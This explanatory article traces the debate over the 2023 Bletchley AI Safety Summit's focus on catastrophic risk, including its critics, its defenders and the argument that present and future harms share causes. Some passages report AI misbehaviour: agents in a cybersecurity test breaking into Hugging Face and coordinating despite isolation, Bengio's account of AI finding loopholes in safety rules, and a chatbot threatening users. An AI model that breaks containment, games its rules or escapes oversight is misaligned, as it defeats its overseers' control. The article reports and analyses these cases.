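# How AI safety advocates defended the Bletchley Summit's focus on catastrophic risk

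## The Bletchley summit, its scope and the objection to it

The AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first international summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened it at Bletchley Park, the estate outside London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The government chose to focus on how people might misuse the most capable AI models and how humans might lose control of them. Trade unions, human rights groups and a number of AI researchers objected that this focus overlooked the harm AI was already doing. Other researchers and organisations defended it.

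About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that one of the prime minister's successes was attracting US vice president Kamala Harris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, Elon Musk, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. China also attended. The guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), has 46 organisations under academia and civil society, 40 from industry, and no trade unions. Half of the industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

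### A field already divided

The dispute began before the summit. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The letter covered risks from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and it cited a 2021 critique of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots".

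Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that critique, agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems.

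The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May, is a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The Center, an American non-profit, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worries about the worst outcomes. Some readers objected that the signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the site fast.ai, objected that industry leaders were proposing rules that "would further cement their power", and questioned whether extinction by AI was as pressing as a war in Ukraine or a changing climate. Sunak announced the summit in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI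 Summit* (2023).

By then, people commonly spoke of two camps. "AI ethics" meant people working mainly on present harms, such as discrimination, wrongful automated decisions, misinformation and surveillance. "AI safety" meant people working mainly on catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example from an AI-assisted biological attack. Catastrophic risk includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. The labels are crude, and many people belong to both camps or to neither.

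### What the government put on the agenda

The UK government set out the summit's scope beforehand in *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023). The paper starts with a broad view of AI safety, saying that the term has no agreed definition and is best understood as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". It counts psychological and economic harms to individuals as well as physical harms to whole nations, so a wrongful dismissal by software would qualify.

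The organisers limited the summit to frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and to a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. They focused on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

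The officials named the problems the summit would leave out (misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation) and wrote that they did not mean to minimise them. They said these problems were "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's domestic policy, and that the summit should complement that work, not duplicate it. They pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process, and in the UK to the government's white paper on AI regulation.

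The officials did not claim that bias matters less than bioweapons, though they did call the need for talks on the frontier "urgent". They accepted that frontier models also cause the wider harms, so they were limiting the summit by type of harm and not simply by type of model. A good part of the defence depends on whether the other forums could deal with those wider harms.

### The roundtables and the Declaration

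The first day had eight roundtables. Four were about risks, and the other four about what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government published the main points in *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023).

Three of the four risk sessions dealt with dangers from frontier AI. The Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne chaired the session on misuse. Participants there concluded that GPT-4 and comparable models make it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that the danger would grow as models improved. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances, where participants expected further surprises and worried that nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous.

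Singapore's minister Josephine Teo led the session on loss of control, which was nicknamed the "Group of Death", according to an attendee quoted in Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. Participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human oversight. But there was too little evidence to rule out the threat from future models, and participants thought that greater restrictions on some frontier development, perhaps even a pause, might be suitable in the near term.

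The remaining risk session, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, dealt with society. Its members concluded that the dangers known frontier AI poses to society amount to "an existential threat" to democracy, human and civil rights, and fairness and equality, adopting a term favoured by those focused on catastrophic risk. They wanted governments to make better use of existing tools, such as privacy and liability rules. But this session was also about frontier AI, so ordinary credit-scoring programs and police crime-prediction software fell outside the titles of all four risk sessions.

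The summit's main text was broader. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Before discussing the most capable models, the signatories listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the issues that need attention, and called all of them "critically important". The declaration's best-known passage concerns the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from those models, whether deliberate or unintentional. Sunak had been pressing other countries to accept that language for weeks, as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023).

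Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, had criticised the fixation on existential risk. He wrote on social media that he was "pleasantly surprised" by how much broader the range of risks had become, according to The Oxford Scientist's article *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. The declaration's wording was indeed broader, but the countries adopted an agenda of their own only for frontier risk. It included a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, national policies to match, and further summits. For bias and privacy, they welcomed what others were doing and promised to cooperate through existing bodies.

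### The distraction objection

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and the American union federation AFL-CIO. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data called the letter a challenge to the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests".

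The full text, which the TUC published, describes a "closed door event" too focused on speculation about remote existential risks. The signatories wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, and gave as examples being fired by an algorithm, being profiled by a lender based on postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". The British government, which hosted the summit, had not put this problem on the agenda.

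Harris made the same case more diplomatically. On 1 November, the day before joining the summit, she spoke at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She then gave the example of an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She proposed that AI safety should mean "the full spectrum of AI risk".

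Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told Bloomberg before the summit that he hoped the "doomer, X-risk [existential risk], 'Terminator'-scenario discourse" would not dominate it. He said he would push for discussion of practical, near-term harms.

These critics share the distraction objection, the claim that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Harris did not deny that AI could be catastrophic. Her argument, combined with the unions', is roughly that heads of government give AI two days and then move on, so whatever fills those two days comes to define "AI safety" for the officials and funders who follow. Present harms already have identifiable victims, while participants in the summit's own session on loss of control could say only that nobody had ruled the danger out.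 The people with direct experience of present harms were mostly not in the room. The order of work also matters, because a test for bioweapons knowledge does nothing for someone an algorithm has just sacked, whereas success against today's problems "will lay the foundations for managing future risks", in the letter's words.

That is a serious argument, and it doesn't assume the organisers acted in bad faith. But it depends on the causal claim that present harms would have got more attention without the focus on catastrophe. The letter and the speech state or imply this without evidence, and researchers have since tried to measure the effect. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that virtually everybody at the summit accepted the need to work on both present harms and catastrophic risks, and called it "a question of degree."

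### The charge of company influence

Some critics made a harsher version of the objection, alleging bad faith or at least self-interest. They argued that the companies building AI benefit when governments worry about hypothetical machines, because the worry makes their products look impressive and draws attention away from their conduct. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial on the AI Now Institute's site, argued that portraying AI as all-powerful encourages nations to race to develop it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that the portrayal lets a narrow group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert.

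The most detailed attempt to make this case against Bletchley is The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), an investigation of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government unit behind the agenda. Its findings concern connections to AI companies and their founders. Paul Christiano, a taskforce member, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had co-founded an investment firm that took money from Hassabis and another DeepMind founder. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, Mila, had received three grants from Google totalling $10 million. The Citizens also objected to money and members from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority.

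Connections of this sort are a good reason to ask for disclosure, but they don't show that anybody changed the agenda to suit a company, and The Citizens didn't trace any decision to one. The industry was also divided, with Gomez and LeCun on one side and Hassabis on the other, so it is too simple to say that Big Tech wanted the summit's focus on catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, accused rivals including Hassabis of playing up existential risk to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Hassabis called the criticism preposterous.

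Hall and Ray argued more cautiously in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) that US technology companies were part of the reason that talk about AI governance had shifted towards catastrophe. They called the companies' involvement a boon, since rules are unlikely to work without the firms' support, but also a barrier to work on misinformation, copyright and threats to democracy. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because they had no invitation to Bletchley. The guest list did include a few critics, such as the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The institute and Mozilla were both among the letter's signatories.

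The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, renewed its criticism in 2025. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argued that work on existential risk had tied governments closer to the industry, because nearly all of it was voluntary and led by companies. It also noted that much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed duties on the largest developers. That opposition fits this argument well, but it fits rather badly with the idea that the companies had talked up catastrophe in order to be regulated for it.

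### The defenders

Several of those who defended the summit's focus had signed the extinction statement. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, agreed at the British government's request to chair an international scientific report on frontier AI. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for far more than a summit when it called for the pause. The Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, had drawn front-page coverage to the risk of extinction five months earlier. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks where Jess Whittlestone was head of AI policy, was the closest of the three to UK policymaking. All three organisations had places at Bletchley, as did Mila.

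Safety advocates defended the summit's focus with three independent arguments. The first is that a summit of governments was the right place to discuss catastrophic risk, whatever other meetings should cover. The second is that present and future harms share causes and remedies, so the people concerned with each should be allies. The third is that attention to catastrophic risk need not reduce attention to present harms.

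## Why a summit should concentrate on catastrophic risk

### The missing forum

The organisers had left AI's wider harms to the bodies already working on them, and kept the agenda narrow mainly because no such body was working on catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack would cross borders, so no government could deal with it alone. Discrimination by a lender or an employer usually falls under one country's law, and that country usually has a regulator to stop it. On this view, heads of government should spend a two-day meeting on the problem that they can only tackle together.

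Six days after the summit closed, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives for it, listed the other forums for MPs: the G7, a UN process, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and "a line in the G20 communiqué" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that none of them had put AI safety at the heart of its work, and that getting it onto the international agenda was an accomplishment in itself. Bengio, who knew the Global Partnership from leading one of its working groups for two years, had said much the same a week before the summit at Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute. Safety, he said, "hasn't been on the radar screen of any organisation yet".

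Clifford also argued that governments, not only companies, had to be involved. A company can't properly test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, because security services hold the most detailed knowledge of such threats. Companies may also have less time to test. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious rival, but Clifford expected commercial pressure to shorten the next round. At Bletchley, nine companies and a group of like-minded governments agreed to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

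Max Reddel also made a technical argument for treating frontier AI separately. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, he called the summit's focus understandable because developers grow these models from data and can't trace how a model reached a decision the way an engineer can trace why a bridge collapsed. This is a good reason to hold a separate meeting about frontier models, but a weaker reason to leave out their biases, which are just as hard to trace. The organisers seem to have partly accepted this, since Clifford told MPs that one roundtable opened with a demonstration of a model giving less ambitious advice to users who appeared to be working class.

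The government referred bias and misinformation to other forums, but these were mostly groups of rich countries. CSIS pointed out that nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. That helps explain why the government wanted a new, wider meeting on catastrophic risk. But it also meant that a Nigerian minister worried about election deepfakes could raise them at Bletchley, where they were a side issue, but not at the G7.

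### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

Seven weeks before the summit, Tegmark and his colleague Anthony Aguirre sent the British government a detailed plan. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) included a draft declaration, which opened by stating that increasingly powerful AI could have catastrophic consequences, that governments, not companies, must lead in preventing them, and that no country can contain the risks within its borders.

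The proposed commitments that followed went well beyond what the countries at Bletchley signed. Governments would require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, monitor large concentrations of computing power, restrict the open release of models above a certain level of capability, and adapt their liability laws. They would also meet every six months and spend more on safety research, and a working group would design a new global agency. The countries at Bletchley did agree to further summits, the first planned for about six months later, but the audits stayed voluntary.

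Tegmark and Aguirre also proposed three sessions for the programme. One was on catastrophic accidents, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as speaker, another was on misuse, with Bengio, and the third was on "existing large-scale harms". The examples for the third were Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used crude income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggested inviting Catherine Holmes, who had led the Robodebt inquiry, and the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen.

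The institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, wanted a broader agenda than the government did. Robodebt, one of its cases, ran on what the institute called "simple algorithms", far less advanced than frontier AI, and would not have fitted any of the four risk sessions at Bletchley. The institute seems to have meant the cases as an introduction, to show officials unfamiliar with the subject that software could already do damage on a national scale. Even so, by using them it conceded that a summit on catastrophic risk could also cover present harms.

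The institute, however, advised the British to leave autonomous weapons off the agenda, because a treaty process was "already emerging at other fora" and covering too many issues could undermine progress on civilian AI. This was again an argument for a division of labour. The institute took the danger of autonomous weapons very seriously, so the argument can't have been a polite way of dismissing the subject.

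Leaving other issues to other forums works only if those forums make progress, and the existence of a committee in Geneva or Paris does not guarantee that. In August, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), the Labour MP Darren Jones described a "standstill at the UN" on autonomous weapons, where Britain itself had at times blocked progress. He saw little hope of global consensus. He also thought that China's presence would keep military questions off the summit's agenda anyway, which is a more practical reason for excluding them than the institute's.

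### How near the danger was

Clifford disputed critics' description of catastrophic risk as remote, telling reporters on the first day that "this summit's focused on next year's models", according to Bloomberg. He thought people often exaggerated the distinction between short-term and long-term risk.

Clifford explained the reasoning to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much. More investment had reliably produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict which new abilities would appear. He therefore thought governments were in "the calm before the storm" and should learn how to test the new models before they arrived. He called the risk from existing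 models "relatively low".

Other defenders of the focus cited different dates. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would surpass people in every domain before 2060. A private-sector delegate quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought that systems with rogue behaviours that people would struggle to control could emerge between 2025 and 2030. These forecasts concern different events. Clifford's argument required only that models would soon be able to help with a cyberattack, which they can do long before they can outdo humans at everything.

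Three years later, the claim looks early but broadly right. The models of 2024 brought no catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment by Bengio and his colleagues that grew out of Bletchley, says that several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that hundreds of agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. These cases concern the two dangers that the British government had put on the agenda, misuse and loss of control, and they make it hard to call either danger remote, though neither case was a catastrophe or shows that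 extinction is likely.

### Low odds and high stakes

Sunak argued that the dangers mattered even if they were distant or improbable. In a speech the week before the summit, reported by Computer Weekly, he told the public not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said the consequences would be incredibly serious, "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are".

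This is an argument from expected harm, meaning the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills ten million people equals an expected ten thousand deaths, which would put it high on any government's list of risks. For extinction the loss is larger still, and there is no second attempt. However, nobody at Bletchley had a reliable figure for the probability, and when the loss is large enough, almost any guess produces an alarming answer. The calculation also leaves out whether a meeting of governments can reduce the risk.

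The Center for AI Safety made a related case for acting early, though not with the summit in mind. It compared AI to COVID-19, where waiting for full understanding before acting would have been a mistake, and warned that the damage from AI might be irreparable by the time it was obvious. It also cited a finding, from a report for the US Defense Department, that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. That figure is about engineering, so it isn't evidence for how early to hold a summit. Safety is indeed expensive to add afterwards, but this applies equally to other AI harms, such as a benefits system that discriminates.

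Institutions are also slow to build. At Chatham House, Bengio complained that the EU's AI Act had taken too many years and was still not well adapted to frontier models, and he expected treaties to take longer. He wanted governments to begin with small steps, such as a register of the largest models and the computing power needed to train them. British officials had started assembling a testing team about six months before the summit, with £100 million for that financial year and the next, but Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible, told MPs he would not call it "fully operational". If a well-funded team in one country needs that long to get going, it seems unwise to wait for clear evidence of danger before starting an international effort.

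Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, who attended the first day, had seen this kind of argument go wrong. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments a decade or two earlier had feared a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". He thought they had acted "in good faith but quite wrongly". The threat proved almost non-existent, and work on it took effort away from fixing the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data every day. Martin argued that effort is finite and that hype about catastrophe can make people less secure.

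Martin's historical comparison is the best objection to the argument from stakes, because the officials he described used the same reasoning as Sunak and were wrong. It doesn't prove that AI will go the same way. Martin still supported the summit, which he called "a very good idea". He also took from the same history the lesson that the internet's designers had built it without security in mind, and that nobody had held a Bletchley-type conversation while there was time. On his account, governments should talk early about how a technology might go wrong, but should be reluctant to base their spending on the most dramatic possibility.

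### Support with conditions

Some researchers who welcomed the summit were uneasy about its scope. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) praised the agreement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. He added that a focus on emerging risks "must not detract from the crucial work" on harms from existing systems, many of which affect vulnerable communities.

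He argued for international action in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. AI chip supply chains span the world, and people use the leading models across borders, so a national regulator can do only part of the job. He also thought governments could not leave the job to the companies. He had helped review the safety policies of the six biggest AI companies against 42 practices recommended by the British government, and none met them all. He also objected that most of the world had been absent from Bletchley, and repeated that extreme risks must not distract from bias, hate speech and misinformation.

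By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was defending the narrow agenda more firmly. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he argued that Bletchley had complemented work on wider issues at the UN, the OECD, the G20 and elsewhere. Trying to bring extreme risk, inclusion and social harms together at a later summit "would be a mistake", he wrote, because it would confuse problems that people understand better separately, set the communities concerned with each against one another, and produce weak results on all of them. He also argued that the United States would accept rules for a few advanced models more readily than rules covering the whole of society.

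The two positions are consistent, since a person can want separate meetings and want both to succeed. But the later argument is about what diplomats can achieve, and it is no reason for someone whose problem is left to the other meeting to expect that meeting to succeed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is harder to count as a defender of the summit's focus. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, Whittlestone and her co-authors recommended that Britain consider more "cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation" to deal with extreme risks. That recommendation supports preparing for catastrophe, but does not necessarily support a summit that deals with little else. Before Bletchley, she told TIME that extreme risks were now getting so much attention that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought British policymakers were neglecting inequality, disinformation and the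 concentration of power, and she had encouraged officials to involve experts in AI ethics. She wanted the summit to produce real accountability, not "pinky promises from companies".

On the summit's first day, the centre also signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), along with the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the session on society. The signatories asked governments to address the full range of AI's risks, starting with real enforcement of existing laws. They called this "critical groundwork" for dealing with later risks. The centre therefore defended attention to catastrophic risk, but hardly an agenda confined to it.

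### A debate the week before

Bengio joined online to discuss the agenda at Chatham House with one of its critics, Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. Bennett was glad that governments were taking an interest, and she granted that Bengio had made a very good case for frontier risks. But she called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". She worried that governments would concentrate on frontier risks and put off the domestic regulation they already knew they needed. She said British regulators probably weren't capable of overseeing the algorithms in their own fields, and she thought the remedy was clear: "we've got some institutions, but they need more capacity."

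Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, gave an everyday example of what was at stake. A parent had told her about a 14-year-old son whose school believed ChatGPT had written his essay. He said it hadn't, but the burden was on him to prove it. Settling a case like that doesn't take an international summit, but the boy needs somebody to appeal to, as would an adult refused a loan. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute said the British public had asked for the same thing. In a survey of about 4,000 people, respondents most wanted laws to make AI safe, followed by the ability to appeal an algorithm's decision to a human.

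Katie O'Donovan of Google was more confident in the existing system and said British regulators were already stepping up. Google had an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, but the government made a similar claim, and the case for a narrow summit depended on it.

Bengio defended the agenda without claiming it was complete. He called the frontier risks that monitoring computing power could address "only part of the picture". His list of greatest worries included damage to democracy, the financial system and the job market, which the organisers had mostly assigned to other forums. He and Bennett disagreed more about how much a two-day meeting should try to cover than about which harms mattered. Bennett's objection would be much weaker if the domestic work was going ahead.

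### Whether the other bodies were ready

The Council of Europe, one of the international bodies on the government's list, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024, and Britain signed it on the first day. Each country still has to ratify and enforce the treaty, so someone refused a loan depends on national regulators with or without it.

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was not convinced that Britain had made the necessary arrangements. He praised the summit as it closed, but noted in the committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) that existential risk was only one of 12 challenges it had identified, and that many of the others needed an urgent response.

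When Clifford and Mian appeared before the committee the following week, Mian said that Britain had expert regulators with broad powers to deal with the wider harms, and that "the gap has been on the safety side". His best example of such a regulator was the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law and had taken at least a couple of significant actions over AI. The government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed, so it had not introduced the AI bill the committee had recommended.

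The MPs were less impressed. Clark pointed to the government's standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms, a very basic protection against wrongful automated decisions. It was voluntary, and public bodies had filed only six reports since its launch in 2022, a year after officials proposed it. The organisers had referred people worried about bias to the government's white paper on AI, which didn't mention the standard. Clark also asked to see the assessment behind the claim that the Information Commissioner had enough powers. Mian at first offered to look into the request, and agreed to supply the assessment only when pressed.

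Earlier in the hearing, Clark had compared Britain with the United States, which had backed the summit and announced a safety institute. In the same week, American officials had drafted rules requiring every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days and report on uses such as matching faces, predicting offending and screening tenants. The Americans were addressing frontier AI and present harms at the same time. Mian replied that Britain was "moving very quickly" on safety, and Clark asked whether bias in tenant screening was not also a safety issue.

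## The argument that the two camps share causes, remedies and opponents

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral researchers from the safety camp, had in effect already answered yes to Clark's question about tenant screening. Both had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, and they most often heard the complaint that it distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they replied that present harms and the risk of extinction "share a common core". They thought setting one against the other made it needlessly hard to deal with the causes of both.

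### Two root causes

The first cause is technical. Developers do not know how to design AI systems that reliably behave as they intend. Brauner and Chan gave the example of an American health system whose software was supposed to allocate care according to need, but discriminated against Black patients, which nobody had intended. The software used health care costs as a proxy for need. If two patients are equally ill, but hospitals have spent $8,000 a year on one and $5,000 on the other, software that ranks patients by cost will put the first ahead, however accurate its figures are. Because of institutional racism, less money had historically been spent on Black patients, so the software ranked them too low.

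The second cause is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability, which rewards organisations for deploying AI before checking it properly. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. In the childcare benefits scandal, which the Future of Life Institute also cited, the Dutch tax authority had replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency. Its false accusations pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. The Dutch case is a slightly imperfect example because a tax authority has no competitors. It was under pressure to save money, and the more important failure was that nobody stopped the officials in time.

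Brauner and Chan then applied the same two causes to more capable systems. They argued that companies under pressure would replace expensive staff with AI, cut safety testing, build general systems instead of narrow ones, which are easier to control, and let AI act with less supervision. AI could come to run much of a society's production, management and armed forces. If developers still could not make such systems pursue the intended goals, people might be marginalised or even die out. They cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expected AI to surpass human cognitive abilities broadly within five to 20 years.

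Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* made the technical link more explicit by treating discrimination by current systems as part of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue what people want. He cited Goodhart's law, by which a measure can seem a good guide to what people care about until a system starts optimising for it. He expected that a slight mismatch between the measure and what people intended would do more damage as systems became more powerful than the people using them.

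A year later, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* described how that could happen. Developers give an AI a goal and a set of safety rules, probably written in ordinary language, which can never cover every case. If the AI can reach the goal without breaking the rules, however they are interpreted, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to look for a loophole, much as a company's lawyers look for a way to make money within the letter of the law. A capable enough system is likely to find an interpretation that fits the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose.

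The hospital software used the measure its designers had chosen and did no searching of that kind. Once somebody noticed the fault, people could pick a better measure, which nobody could do after a loss of control. The two cases start from the same mistake, but a hospital can fix its software without learning much about how to control a system that resists being fixed. The second cause applies more fully to both cases, because an organisation that deploys software without outside checks is dangerous whether the software ranks patients or runs a power grid.

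Bengio named the concentration of power as another shared cause. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed him in autumn 2023 for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio said that concentrated power was behind many of the present harms people complained about, and that companies could turn economic dominance from AI into political dominance. He also described a "dangerous race" in which a newcomer that cut corners on safety and human rights could win the market with cheaper products.

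### Remedies for both

If the causes are the same, some of the remedies should be too. Brauner and Chan proposed four. They wanted democratic oversight of computing power and data, the main inputs to AI, so that governments would know who was using large amounts of computing power and for what. They meant this to limit the risks from powerful models and to help people such as welfare claimants, who had little say when officials automated the benefits system. They also wanted independent auditors to examine AI companies, with a standards body to set the rules and national agencies to enforce them. Auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and might one day catch a model subverting human control or copying itself.

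They also wanted meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI for very dangerous purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons. Human oversight would help both a family wrongly flagged for fraud and anyone worried about AI taking over military decisions. Their fourth proposal was that companies spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and transparent and on studying its social effects, and that governments fund far more research outside the industry.

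Audits and human oversight look useful against both kinds of harm. It is harder to make that case for monitoring computing power, because a tax authority can profile parents without a supercomputer, so a government that tracked every large training run could still miss a case like the Dutch scandal.

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* went further towards the other camp by borrowing three of its proposals. Two came from the AI Now Institute. The first would make developers legally liable, so that they could not use a disclaimer to pass all responsibility to their customers. The second would regulate models throughout their development, including their training data. The third, human oversight, came from the European Union's draft AI Act. The Center argued that liability would help people harmed by misinformation or bias and give companies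 a reason to take safety seriously from the start.

It expected rules on training data to reduce bias, protect copyright and slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". The passages it quoted from AI Now did not mention the last of these benefits. Politicians often pass laws that people support for different reasons, but these two groups would disagree once a regulator had to decide how strict the data rules should be.

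A week before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth movement, wrote to US congressional leaders. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), called for a federal licensing system run by a new agency modelled on the one that regulates car safety. The system would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would check for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before getting a licence, developers of advanced systems would have to show that their systems were "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

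This proposal was much broader than the government's agenda for Bletchley, since it could cover lending software as well as the next GPT. It also matched the Future of Life Institute's earlier advice to the summit's organisers. *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* proposed a session on existing harms and listed three traps the summit should avoid, including focusing only on existential threats or only on current events.

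Bengio wanted governments to ban the counterfeiting of human identities as severely as they ban counterfeit money, to require labels on machine-generated content, and to make people register in person for internet accounts. He thought these measures would protect democracy from disinformation now and also reduce existential risk, since manipulating people is one way a dangerous AI could act in the world. In-person registration would harm people who need to be anonymous online, a present harm he didn't discuss when he proposed it.

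Bengio also put the argument in terms of values. "We all want progress, safety, and democracy," he told Obsolete, and people did not have to choose between them. He and Daniel Privitera wrote a TIME essay about the same three values, proposing policies meant to serve all of them and warning against false polarisation. This argument works well against the view that safety and democracy are opposites, but it is less help to an official deciding whether to delay a useful product for another three months of tests.

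### A common opponent

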